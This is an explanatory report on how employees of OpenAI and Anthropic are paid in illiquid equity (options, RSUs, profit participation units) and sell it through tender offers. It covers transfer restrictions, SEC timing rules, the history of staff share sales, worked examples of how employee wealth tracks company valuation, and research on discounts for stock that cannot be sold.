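# Tender offers and illiquid equity at AI labs: how staff wealth is tied to company valuation

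## What AI lab employees own and why they cannot freely sell it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both grew as private companies, with no shares listed on a stock exchange. Both pay their employees partly in equity, meaning shares or claims that can turn into shares. Employees of a listed company can normally sell their shares on the exchange. Employees of a private lab usually have to wait for the company to organise a sale, most often a tender offer, in which holders may sell at one set price for a fixed period. Until then the equity is illiquid, so an employee may hold millions on paper and still be unable to use it for a deposit on a flat. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. OpenAI was still private in late October.

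Young companies pay employees in equity partly to save cash, since a grant costs no cash when it is made. *OpenAI isn't selling equity* (Raines) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $5 billion in 2024 and relied on outside capital. Equity also gives employees a reason to stay, because they earn it over years and forfeit the unearned part if they leave. Competition has pushed the amounts up. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reports that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers rose more than 30% in twelve months, while the average start-up hire in 2025 received half as many shares as the average hire in 2022.

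### Options and restricted stock units

An option is the right to buy one share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which is set when the company grants the option. If the share is later worth more, the holder can buy it at the exercise price and keep the difference. If it is worth less, the holder lets the option lapse.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30 when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Employees earn granted equity through time worked, which is called vesting. A quarter of Rao's options vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. This is the usual four-year schedule for start-ups, with a one-year "cliff" before which the employee has earned nothing. OpenAI had dropped the cliff by December 2025, so new hires there earn equity from their first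 day. Walker guesses that OpenAI worries more about failing to hire a good researcher than about one leaving after six months with a considerable sum.

Vested options are not easily turned into cash. At the end of 2025, Rao could exercise 5,756,350 of his options, but he would have had to pay Anthropic about $7.5 million and might also have owed tax. The shares he received would have had no public market.

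A restricted stock unit (RSU) requires no such payment. It is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. It keeps some value even if the share price falls below its grant-day level, whereas an option would then be worthless. Anthropic's RSUs have two conditions, both of which must be met, according to NDTV Profit's report on the company's registration statement, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The employee must serve, in most cases for four years, and the registration statement for the share offering must take effect.

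For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received 1,717,000 RSUs in June 2025. One-twelfth of them, about 143,000, reached their service date on 20 February 2026, but he received no shares then because no registration statement was in effect. An engineer with the same terms would also have had no shares from the RSUs to sell in a tender. The months of service still counted, and would produce shares once the registration took effect.

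One advantage of this arrangement is that staff do not owe tax on their shares before they can sell some to pay it. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, explains that RSU shares are taxed as ordinary income when they arrive, and that companies often sell some immediately to cover the tax.

The listing condition also kept much of Anthropic's equity pay out of its accounts. The company reported stock-based compensation of $1.2 billion for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. Those are large sums for a workforce that grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Yet they included nothing for these RSUs up to June 2026, because Anthropic did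 not yet consider the listing condition probable. If the offering had closed on 30 June, NDTV Profit reports, the company would have booked $2.9 billion for RSUs immediately. It expected a further $23.7 billion of RSU expense over a weighted average of about 2.1 years, and $3.1 billion for other awards. After June the board approved roughly 91 million more RSUs, worth $5.8 billion when granted, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. These accounting costs are based on the awards' estimated value at grant, so they can be far below what the awards would sell for after the share price rises. OpenAI, as a private company, has filed no comparable prospectus.

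### OpenAI's profit participation units

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors and employees could make from it. Because of this structure, OpenAI could not simply give staff shares, so it gave them profit participation units (PPUs). According to Raines, a PPU entitled its holder to a percentage of the company's future profits but not to a stake in the company itself. Holders had nothing to exercise and no purchase price to pay.

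PPUs had a weakness because OpenAI had no profits. A PPU was worth whatever an investor who expected profits would pay for it, and Raines pointed out that a holder who never sold would end up with nothing if the company never made money. An ordinary share in a loss-making company can still pay off if another firm buys the company or it goes public, but for a PPU holder in 2024, a sale to an investor was the only near-term prospect of cash.

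The cap on returns made the units even harder to value. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that OpenAI capped returns for its first outside investors at 100 times their investment and negotiated the cap separately with later investors. The post could not determine how employee equity fitted in.

OpenAI replaced its profit-sharing units with more traditional stock in 2025. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati) reported the plan in May, and on 28 October the board chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalisation was complete. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every holder now has the same kind of stock, which rises and falls in proportion to the value of the whole company. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held 26% at closing and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and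 former employees shared the remaining 47% with other investors, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for staff.

The change gave employees with old PPUs common stock in place of a claim on distributions that might never come. Aspiriant notes that newer hires often receive RSUs instead, which are taxed differently. Selling the older equity typically produces a capital gain, while RSUs may count as ordinary income when a sale or listing comes. OpenAI's staff held a more conventional type of security in November 2025 than in September, but they still needed the company's help to sell it because the conversion did not create a market.

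### Why a holder cannot simply find a buyer

Staff cannot freely sell their equity because of the contracts under which they hold it, not because buyers are scarce. Brokers and online marketplaces quote prices for shares in private companies, and in the autumn of 2026 several quoted prices for Anthropic shares.

Private companies commonly require holders to get the company's consent before transferring shares. In June 2024 CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* described an internal OpenAI document on how share sales worked. Most sellers used tender offers, which OpenAI hoped to hold about once a year if company and market conditions allowed. Former employees who had joined competitors sold outside the tender offers, and only to OpenAI or to investors it had approved in advance. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private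 companies generally have wide discretion over how they handle equity repurchases. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI also makes staff wait two years before they can cash out. With vesting from day one, a new employee can therefore own equity within months but be barred from selling it for most of two years.

Another common term is a right of first refusal, which lets the company buy an employee's shares on the same terms an outsider has offered. If an outsider offers $50 a share, the employee must take that offer to the company before selling. The employee gets $50 a share either way, but many outsiders will not bid because they may spend time and legal fees on a purchase that the company can take over at the last moment.

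Some holders may want to sell without permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both stated that they do not recognise unauthorised transfers. They can enforce this because a company keeps the register of its own shareholders. A buyer who is not on the register cannot vote the shares, sell them in a later tender offer or receive listed stock after a flotation, and has only a claim against the seller. Selling a promise to hand over the shares later can cause the same problem, since a contract can forbid indirect transfers too. A sensible buyer will stay away or ask for a steep discount.

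Limited access to information also makes private sales difficult. OpenAI told staff that in earlier tender offers it had disclosed detailed financial data and unpublished facts about its dealings with Microsoft. Someone who buys privately from an employee has no right to see this information, and the employee may have no right to share it.

### From one share price to a valuation

A company's headline valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The price usually comes from the latest funding round. A "fully diluted" share count includes both existing shares and those the company owes to holders of options, RSUs and convertible debt.

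Disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus imply that the company is worth about $1.2 trillion, based on about 16.9 billion shares at roughly $71.43 each. The share count comes from the 846,840,960 shares that Anthropic gave to a fund for public benefit, which IBTimes UK reports were 5% of the fully diluted total in June 2026. Protos calculated the price, which is for 30 September, from a footnote on donated shares. Anthropic had booked a $2 billion expense for about 28 million of them.

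A company's valuation can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on which shares are counted. When Anthropic proposed to sell shares at up to $78, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) valued the company at about $1.02 trillion at that price, counting only shares that would be outstanding after the offering. At the same price, the June count of 16.9 billion gives $1.32 trillion, before the company issues any new shares. Much of the difference is equity that staff had not yet turned into shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports a final offer price of $83, for a fully diluted valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

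The value of an employee's holding depends on the share price, which tends to grow more slowly than the company's valuation because the company keeps issuing new shares. Between the funding rounds of September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation grew a little over fivefold, from $183 billion to $965 billion. Its share price grew about fourfold, from $14.10 to $58.90, according to Protos.

Holders could not all have sold at $58.90. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists $41.29 billion raised in May 2026 at that price ($589.01 before Anthropic split each share into ten), which is a little over 4% of the $965 billion valuation. The price was what some investors agreed to pay for a small stake in the company, on terms they negotiated. Investors in such rounds often get protections that ordinary staff shares lack, such as a right to be repaid first if the company is sold. Buying everyone's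 shares at $58.90 would have taken more than twenty times as much money, and a rush of sellers would have driven the price down long before investors raised that much.

Even careful estimates of a share's value differed. The board's September figure of $71.43 included a deduction because the shares were hard to sell. Nasdaq Private Market, a trading platform, indicated $85.10 on 9 October, and the data provider Notice put the price at the equivalent of $90.80 later that month. An employee calculating their net worth that October could have been off by a fifth, depending on which figure they used.

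Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, IBTimes UK reports. That figure is the estimated value of the shares minus an average exercise price of $2.89 per share. Holders could already exercise options accounting for about $50.1 billion of the total. In the company's tender offer that April, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold $4.66 billion of stock at $25.91 a share.

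## How a tender offer works and the sales held so far

Anthropic's April 2026 sale followed the same steps as most tender offers at private companies. The company agrees to hold a sale and settles a price with the buyers. It decides which holders may sell and how much each may offer, then gives them a few weeks to choose. After the deadline, it adds up the orders, reduces them if they exceed what the buyers will pay for, and makes sure the sellers are paid. Press reports give the most detail about OpenAI's sale at the end of 2024, when the Japanese technology investor SoftBank bought equity from current and former staff.

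### Starting a sale and setting the price

The push for OpenAI's 2024 tender offer came from the buyer, SoftBank. It had put $500 million into OpenAI's funding round that October, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, kept asking for a larger stake, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC10 Boston (2024). The round had closed, but employees still had equity to sell.

Staff can also press for a sale. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, says a company feels a lot of pressure to provide cash once employees have fully vested and held on for a while (cited in Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). But management decides whether and when to hold a sale. OpenAI's last three sales were about ten months apart.

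The price usually comes from the latest funding round. SoftBank paid $210 a unit, the same price investors had paid two months earlier in a round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Reusing the price saves the company from negotiating a new one. It is also often a good deal for staff, who get the same price as investors even though the investors' shares may carry better protections.

However, a funding-round price can go out of date quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the plan on 4 February, while the company was still negotiating the funding round that set the price. Staff sold in April at $25.91 a share, and in May new investors paid $58.90. Stock that an employee sold for $1 million in April would have been worth about $2.3 million at the May price. Management also chooses whether a tender comes before or after the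 next round, and it usually knows more than its engineers do about how talks with investors are going.

Reports on a single sale often give two valuations, one that excludes the money investors have just put in ("pre-money") and one that includes it ("post-money"). Anthropic's February round raised $30 billion and valued the company at $350 billion pre-money and $380 billion post-money. OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion and valued the company at $730 billion pre-money and $852 billion post-money. An employee's price per share is the same under either valuation.

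### Who may sell, and how much

Employees can sell only vested equity, and the labs have added a waiting period. Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that OpenAI limited its 2024 sale to holders whose grants were more than two years old. About 400 current and former employees qualified, when the company employed more than 2,000 people. Someone who joined in January 2023 missed the sale by a month and had to wait until October 2025. The wait turned out to be profitable because OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled by then, but employees could not have counted on that in 2024.

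Anthropic's first tender, in May 2025, was open to people who had been with the company for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the requirement to one year for the 2026 sale. The change mattered a good deal because the company was growing so fast, and a two-year rule in early 2026 would have excluded everyone who had joined since early 2024.

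The two kinds of rule also treat a long-serving employee's newer grants differently. At OpenAI in 2024, a researcher with five years' service could not sell equity from a grant made the previous year, because holders had to have owned what they sold for two years. Under a service rule like Anthropic's, the same researcher would qualify, and could sell whatever part of the newer grant had vested, provided it had already produced shares. (Anthropic's RSUs had not, because of their listing condition.)

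The seller cap is the most that one person may sell. OpenAI set it at $10 million in 2024, or about 47,600 units at $210 per unit. In 2025, Anthropic let each seller offer up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. The dollar limit was the tighter of the two for anyone holding more than $10 million of stock. An employee with $1 million of stock could sell $200,000, while one with $50 million could sell $2 million, or 4%.

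The reports on OpenAI's 2024 sale mention no percentage limit. If there was none, an employee with $8 million of eligible equity could sell all of it and have no further stake until newer grants came through. Under Anthropic's terms, every seller kept at least four-fifths of what they had. A company that wants staff to keep caring about the share price has good reason to prefer a percentage limit.

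Management sets all of these terms. Until June 2024, OpenAI's rules also let the company decide who could take part in a sale, NBC10 Boston reports. OpenAI dropped that policy after current and former employees complained, and said both groups could join its annual tenders on equal terms.

### The election window

Once the terms are settled, eligible holders receive the offer and decide whether to sell and how much. OpenAI's staff had until 24 December 2024 to choose.

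Under US securities law, a bidder must keep a tender offer open for at least twenty business days from the date it first publishes the offer or sends it to holders (Rule 14e-1, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 14E*). The regulation covers any tender offer for securities (CustomsMobile), so private companies must follow the rule too. CNBC first reported OpenAI's offer in late November 2024, about twenty business days before Christmas Eve.

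On 16 April 2026 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, halved the minimum time some offers must stay open. Under the order (SEC, 2026), a private company may close an offer after ten business days if it meets three main conditions: the company or a subsidiary it wholly owns must be the buyer, it must pay a fixed price entirely in cash, and it must give holders timely notice of any change in terms. Outside investors who buy private shares cannot use the shorter period, as Goodwin's *SEC Shortens Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026) also points out.

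The law firm behind Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines* (2026) compares the old periods, which still bind outside buyers, with the new ones:

| Minimum time | Outside investor buys the shares | Private company buys its own shares for fixed cash |
|---|---|---|
| From the opening of the offer | 20 business days | 10 business days |
| After a change in price or size | 10 business days | 5 business days |
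| After any other material change | 5 business days | 2 business days |

A company that buys slightly more than it planned, by up to 2% of the securities concerned, does not have to extend the offer. The day a company announces a change counts toward the five-day or two-day period only if holders hear of the change by 9 a.m. Eastern time.

The change halves the time an employee has to read the company's accounts and find a tax adviser before making what may be the largest financial decision of their life. But a shorter window also leaves less time for events to upset the sale, and the SEC gave reduced exposure to market fluctuations as one of its reasons. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, before a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion had closed.

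Management picks the opening date and can keep an offer open longer than the legal minimum. It also controls much of what holders learn before they decide, although the SEC notes in its order that the laws against fraud and manipulation still apply to offers on the shorter timetable.

### When holders offer more than the buyers will take

Buyers commit a fixed sum, and holders may offer more stock than that sum can buy. The company then reduces the amount holders can sell, which is called the cutback. Suppose the buyers commit $1.5 billion and holders offer $2 billion. If the company treats everyone alike, each holder sells 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, of the shares they offered. An employee who offered $4 million of shares sells $3 million and keeps the rest.

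An employee who expects a cutback has a reason to offer more stock than they want to sell. Someone who wants to sell $3 million can offer $4 million, expecting the order to be cut to $3 million. But if every holder raises their order by a third, the offers total $2.67 billion and each seller gets only 56%. The employee who offered $4 million then sells $2.25 million, the same amount they would have sold if everyone had offered only what they wanted to sell. A seller cap helps limit these inflated orders because nobody can offer more than the cap.

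The company can also give some sellers priority. Goldman reports that in OpenAI's 2024 sale, current employees had priority over former ones, and every eligible current employee could sell up to the full $10 million. If current staff had offered $1.2 billion of the $2 billion in the example and former staff the other $800 million, current staff would have sold everything they offered. Former staff would have shared the remaining $300 million and sold 37.5% of what they offered, before accounting for the minimum OpenAI guaranteed them. So OpenAI's promise of equal participation did not cover the order in which it filled requests.

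SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity, and OpenAI said $2 billion was eligible for sale. If everyone had offered all they could, $400 million would have gone unsold. The cutback would have begun once holders offered more than 80% of the eligible equity. With about 400 people eligible, the average holder could offer about $5 million, half the cap.

Management can avoid a cutback by finding more money. In August 2025, OpenAI's staff planned to sell about $6 billion of shares, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). The sale had grown to $6.6 billion by the time it closed in October.

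### Closing, payment and tax

At closing, the buyers pay and the company records them in its share register as the new owners of the shares. Rule 14e-1 requires buyers to pay promptly after the offer expires and to promptly return any shares they did not accept, according to TenderOffer.co's *Rule 14e-1*, an unofficial glossary. An employee whose order the company has cut back keeps the unsold shares.

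An employee's after-tax proceeds depend on the kind of equity they sold. Gains on stock held for more than a year are taxed at a top federal rate of 20%, while pay, including RSU shares, is taxed at a top rate of 37%. On $10 million, the difference is up to $1.7 million before surcharges and state tax. Two job offers with the same headline value can therefore be worth different amounts to a recruit after tax if they contain different kinds of equity.

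People with options must also pay the exercise price. An employee who exercised options at Anthropic's average price of $2.89 and sold the shares in the April tender would have kept about $23 of the $25.91 per share, before tax. To sell $1 million of stock, the employee would have had to exercise roughly 38,600 options, at a cost of about $112,000. If the employee exercised and sold at the same time, the gain would normally count as pay.

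Wilson notes that tax can also fall due before there is any cash to pay it. A tender offer solves this problem for those allowed to take part. Someone who owes tax after exercising options, but hasn't worked at the company long enough to take part, has to find the money elsewhere.

### The sales so far

The main sales at OpenAI and Anthropic are these. A dash stands where there is no firm figure.

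| Company and date | Valuation | Amount sold | Buyer | Cap per seller | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2021 | About $14 billion | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, spring 2023 | $27–29 billion | About $300 million | Venture capital firms | – | – |
| OpenAI, planned for late 2023 | $86 billion | – | Investors led by Thrive Capital | – | – |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | SoftBank | $10 million | Two years from grant |
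| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer | $30 million | Two years |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | – | – |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $61.5 billion | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic | 20% of holding, up to $2 million | Two years' service |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $350 billion (pre-money) | $4.66 billion | Outside investors | – | One year's service |

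The list for OpenAI is incomplete. Wilson reports that The Information counted at least eight OpenAI sales in the five years to June 2026, which paid employees more than $9 billion. The sales of late 2024 and October 2025 account for about $8.1 billion of that, and the others, at least six, paid only around $1 billion in total. Staff had chances to sell for most of OpenAI's history, but the sums were small compared with the later sales. The August 2026 purchase then paid almost as much as all the earlier sales combined.

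The Information estimated that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold a combined $14 billion of shares by June 2026. That closely matches the separate figures of a little over $9 billion at OpenAI and about $5 billion from Anthropic's two tenders.

Anthropic's second tender was far larger than its first but fell short of its planned size. The company had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion from outside investors, according to Outlook Business. Holders sold only $4.66 billion of stock, IBTimes UK reports. Buyers wanted more stock than holders offered, so the company did not need to cut back sellers' orders, and many staff evidently preferred to keep their shares.

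Other large private companies, such as Stripe, SpaceX and Databricks, have also arranged sales for their employees, though few have come near these amounts. Wilson cites data from Carta, which manages share records for private companies, showing that their employees sold roughly $1.7 billion of stock in 2025. OpenAI's October sale was nearly four times as large, so Carta's total evidently excludes it.

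### OpenAI's sale of October 2025

More than 600 current and former employees sold shares in October 2025, for a total of $6.6 billion. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. The two-year holding rule still applied, so the sellers were mostly people who had joined by the autumn of 2023. Someone hired in October 2023 on a four-year vesting schedule had vested about half of their first grant by the time of the sale.

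The 75 people who sold the maximum of $30 million each received $2.25 billion in total, which left $4.35 billion for everyone else. With 600 sellers, the other 525 would have averaged about $8.3 million. The true number of sellers was somewhat higher, so the average was somewhat lower. With 650 sellers, it would have been about $7.6 million. Many people may have sold far less than the average.

About an eighth of the sellers therefore received about a third of the money. They would have received more without a cap if any of them had more shares they wanted to sell. OpenAI had tripled the cap since 2024. Under the old limit of $10 million, these 75 sellers could have sold only $750 million of shares between them instead of $2.25 billion. The whole sale would then have totaled at most $5.1 billion, and less if any of the other sellers also sold more than $10 million.

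Investors paid $6.6 billion for about 1.3% of OpenAI, at a $500 billion valuation. They bought existing shares from staff, so OpenAI received none of the money and the total number of shares did not change.

### OpenAI buys from its own staff

OpenAI changed this arrangement in August 2026. It bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees itself, without outside investors, Mint reports. The purchase valued the company at $852 billion, the same as in the March funding round. According to Wilson, planning had begun in June, in the same week the company filed draft papers for a stock market listing.

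The change would have made little difference to employees who sold, since the cash was the same whoever paid it. It mattered more to the company and to those who kept their shares, because OpenAI used its own money, which had been raised to build the business. The sum was equal to almost 6% of the $122 billion that investors had agreed to put in that March.

In return, the remaining holders own slightly more of the company, assuming OpenAI cancelled the shares it bought, as companies usually do. The $7 billion purchase covered about 0.8% of the stock. A person who owned 0.1% of OpenAI before the sale would own about 0.1008% afterwards, but the company would have $7 billion less in cash. If $852 billion was a fair valuation, the two effects cancel out and each remaining share is worth the same as before.

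If the valuation was wrong, one group of staff gained at the expense of another. Mint reports that Altman had been inclined towards a listing at $1 trillion. At that valuation, the shares OpenAI bought for $7 billion would be worth about $8.2 billion, and the holders who had not sold would gain the extra $1.2 billion. If OpenAI was really worth only $600 billion, it paid $7 billion for shares worth $4.9 billion, and the remaining holders bore the loss of about $2.1 billion. If OpenAI kept its two-year rule, those holders would have included recent recruits, who could not have sold even if they thought the price too high. When SoftBank bought the shares in 2024, any such gain or loss went to SoftBank instead of the remaining holders.

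OpenAI declined to comment, so its reasons for buying the shares itself are not public. One possible reason is the SEC's order, which lets a company buying its own shares finish in ten business days. Gunderson Dettmer had predicted in the spring that the order would lead more private companies to buy their own shares. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid bringing in new shareholders or testing its price with investors shortly before a possible listing.

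Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from buying the shares itself in 2025, when they cost a few hundred million dollars, to using outside investors in 2026. If it had paid for the $5 billion to $6 billion sale it was planning, it would have spent between a sixth and a fifth of the $30 billion it had just raised.

A company that buys the shares itself has more control over the terms, because no investor has to agree to the price, size or date before the offer opens. It still has to persuade staff to sell, and its board answers to the other shareholders for the price. In 2024, SoftBank put its own money at risk at $210 a unit. When OpenAI bought shares from its staff, it used a valuation that outside investors had agreed to, but by August 2026 that agreement was five months old.

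## How an employee's wealth comes to depend on growth and leadership

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth a combined $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though early staff hold far more than recent recruits. This is paper wealth, and the calculation behind it is short:

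paper wealth = units held × price

The cash an employee can get from a tender offer takes more working out:

cash = units sold × price − exercise cost − tax

An employee can sell at most their eligible units or the number the seller cap allows, whichever is smaller, less any cutback.

A higher price raises an employee's paper wealth but not always the cash they can get by selling. An employee who has reached a dollar cap sells fewer units for the same money when the price rises, and the part they cannot sell grows.

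### One grant at OpenAI, 2021 to 2026

Suppose an OpenAI engineer received equity worth $2 million at the end of 2021, at that year's valuation of about $14 billion, and earned it evenly over four years. Assume also that between each valuation below and the next, OpenAI issued enough new shares to shrink every existing holder's slice of the company by 10%. The 10% is a guess. At Anthropic, new shares shrank existing holdings by about a fifth between September 2025 and May 2026 alone. If the engineer sold nothing, the grant would have grown like this:

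| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Whole grant | Vested part |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $14 billion | $2.0 million | None |
| Spring 2023 | $28 billion | $3.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Late 2023 | $86 billion | $10.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | $16.4 million | $12.3 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $46.9 million | $44.9 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | $71.9 million | $71.9 million |

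OpenAI's valuation rose about 61-fold over the period, and the grant's value rose about 36-fold. Without dilution, the grant would have reached $122 million. The engineer had agreed to $500,000 of equity a year, but by late 2024 the equity earned in the last year of the grant was worth $4.1 million. The job hadn't changed, and the increase came from investors valuing the company more highly.

Suppose the engineer sold as much as possible in the late 2024 sale. The vested part was worth $12.3 million, but the cap was $10 million. At the top federal rates, the engineer would have kept about $8 million if the proceeds counted as a capital gain and $6.3 million if they counted as pay, before state tax and surcharges.

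About $6.4 million of the grant, or 39%, would have stayed unsold, because $4.1 million had not vested and $2.3 million was over the cap. By October 2025 this remainder would have been worth $18.2 million, more than the whole grant was worth before the sale. So within a year, an engineer who had sold as much as the rules allowed would have had more wealth tied to OpenAI's valuation than before selling.

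The cap matters much more for an employee with a larger holding. Someone with ten times the grant could also have sold only $10 million in 2024, leaving 94% of the holding unsold.

### From growth and leaders to the share price

Investors who buy shares in a lab are paying mostly for future growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The November listing valued the company at roughly 22 times its annualized revenue of about $67 billion.

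A rough calculation shows how much the valuation depends on the growth rate. Suppose investors want to earn 15% a year for five years, and expect the company to be worth eight times its annual revenue at the end. To justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, revenue would have to grow by about 41% a year. If investors came to expect 30% instead, the same calculation would give just under $1 trillion, and every employee's paper wealth would fall by a third even though revenue was still growing fast.

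Small disappointments can also move the price. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter, but thezvi estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's value by about 4%, or $400,000 for an employee with $10 million of stock. The fall might have been larger if traders had not already known that Anthropic was having a difficult few months.

Expected growth depends partly on who runs the company, because its leaders have to raise capital, secure computing power and retain researchers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Investors have to trust its leaders to find enough customers to pay for those commitments.

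Anthropic's shareholders cannot easily replace those people. The seven founders together own a single class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their say in how that share is voted. This protects employees by making a sudden change of leadership less likely. But if the founders make bad decisions, employees and other shareholders may see the share price fall without being able to intervene.

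Growth depends on the rest of the staff too. The listing valuation came to about $283 million per employee. Mint also reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, so the company may need fewer engineers for a given amount of work. But it would then depend more on the people who decide what the models should build.

*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examines American companies that had let their executives' options vest early. When a chief executive chose to leave one of these companies, its shares returned 1.5% less than expected over the three days around the announcement, an average loss of $29 million. A 1.5% fall in late 2024 would have cost the engineer in the example about $245,000.

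The loss when a leader leaves a lab could be much larger than the average at ordinary listed companies, because researchers may leave too. It could also be smaller if investors think the successor is better. That average doesn't show which is more likely at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### When a sale is pending

A tender offer that has not closed adds another risk, because the price can change or the sale can fall through. OpenAI's staff faced this in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman before their sale had closed. An employee in that position can estimate the expected cash by multiplying each possible payment by its probability and adding the results:

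expected cash = (chance of closing as planned × planned cash) + (chance of closing at a lower price × reduced cash) + (chance of withdrawal × 0)

The engineer's sale in late 2024 was expected to bring in $8 million after capital gains tax. Suppose it had instead happened at half the price, or not at all. At half the price, the vested units would have been worth $6.1 million. The engineer could have sold all of them without reaching the cap, and would have kept about $4.9 million after tax. The cash would have fallen by only 39%, because the engineer could have sold more units than at the full price.

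In the table, the two bad outcomes are equally likely.

| Chance of closing as planned | Chance of closing at half price | Chance of withdrawal | Expected cash after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | $7.7 million |
| 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | $6.6 million |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | $5.2 million |
| 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | $3.8 million |

Each ten-point drop in the chance that the deal closes as planned costs the engineer about $550,000 in expected value. That is more than most people earn in several years, and bad enough news can cause such a drop in an afternoon.

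The zero for a withdrawn sale covers only the cash from that sale, since the engineer would still own the units. If the company withdrew because markets were briefly in turmoil, the main effect might be a year's delay. If it withdrew because its chief executive and many researchers had left, the units would probably also be worth much less. The engineer's salary comes from the same company, so the sale proceeds, the value of the units and the salary could all be at risk at once.

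### What it costs to hold wealth that cannot be sold

The same equity is worth less to an employee with nearly everything in one company than to a pension fund that owns a thousand stocks and can absorb the loss of one. Economists have tried to work out how much less. Hall and Murphy, in *The Trouble with Stock Options*, argue that risk-averse employees who cannot spread their risk value options at significantly less than the options cost the company. They measure an option's value to the holder as the amount of certain cash that would leave the holder equally well off.

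For example, suppose an employee has $200,000 in savings and shares that will be worth either $2 million or nothing, with equal chances. An investor with many other holdings might pay close to $1 million for the shares. Assume the employee would dislike halving their total wealth exactly as much as they would like doubling it. That employee would accept about $463,000. With $2 million in savings, the same person would want about $828,000. (The figures are illustrative and do not come from Hall and Murphy.)

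The NBER paper *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* also supports a complaint executives often make, that their pay is overstated. Companies commonly value options with the Black-Scholes formula, which was designed for options that people can trade freely, so the results are too high for executives who cannot trade theirs. After an adjustment for risk, executive pay had grown much more modestly than the headline figures suggested. The same adjustment would shrink the growth in pay at AI labs, though nobody has published a figure for it.

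Hall and Murphy consider options for lower-level employees even more problematic than options for executives. Their preferred explanation for why companies grant so many options is that boards underestimate their cost. A lab short of cash could easily make the same mistake.

Their results come from a model, and the size of the discount depends on how much the holder dislikes risk. People who join an AI start-up may mind risk less than most people do. Options at Anthropic are also unusual because the share price is far above the exercise price. At a share price of $83 and the average exercise price of $2.89, a 10% fall in the shares reduces the value of an option by 10.4%, so these options behave almost exactly like shares. Research on shares that people cannot sell is therefore a closer match.

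*Paper Millionaires* (Kahl, Liu and Longstaff, 2003) models a shareholder who cannot sell a block of stock for a set period but can still adjust their other investments. The restriction costs the shareholder more when it lasts longer, when the stock is more volatile and when the stock makes up more of their wealth. They can protect themselves a little by keeping other savings out of investments that tend to fall along with the company, but a lab employee whose only real asset is the equity has few other savings to move.

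Longstaff (2014), in *Valuing Thinly-Traded Assets*, modelled illiquidity as a limit on when an investor may sell, and found discounts approaching 30% to 50% in some cases. Real transactions also show large discounts. *Discounts on Restricted Stock* compares shares that holders could not resell for two years with freely traded shares in the same companies. Even creditworthy companies had to cut the price by more than 30% to sell a large block of restricted shares.

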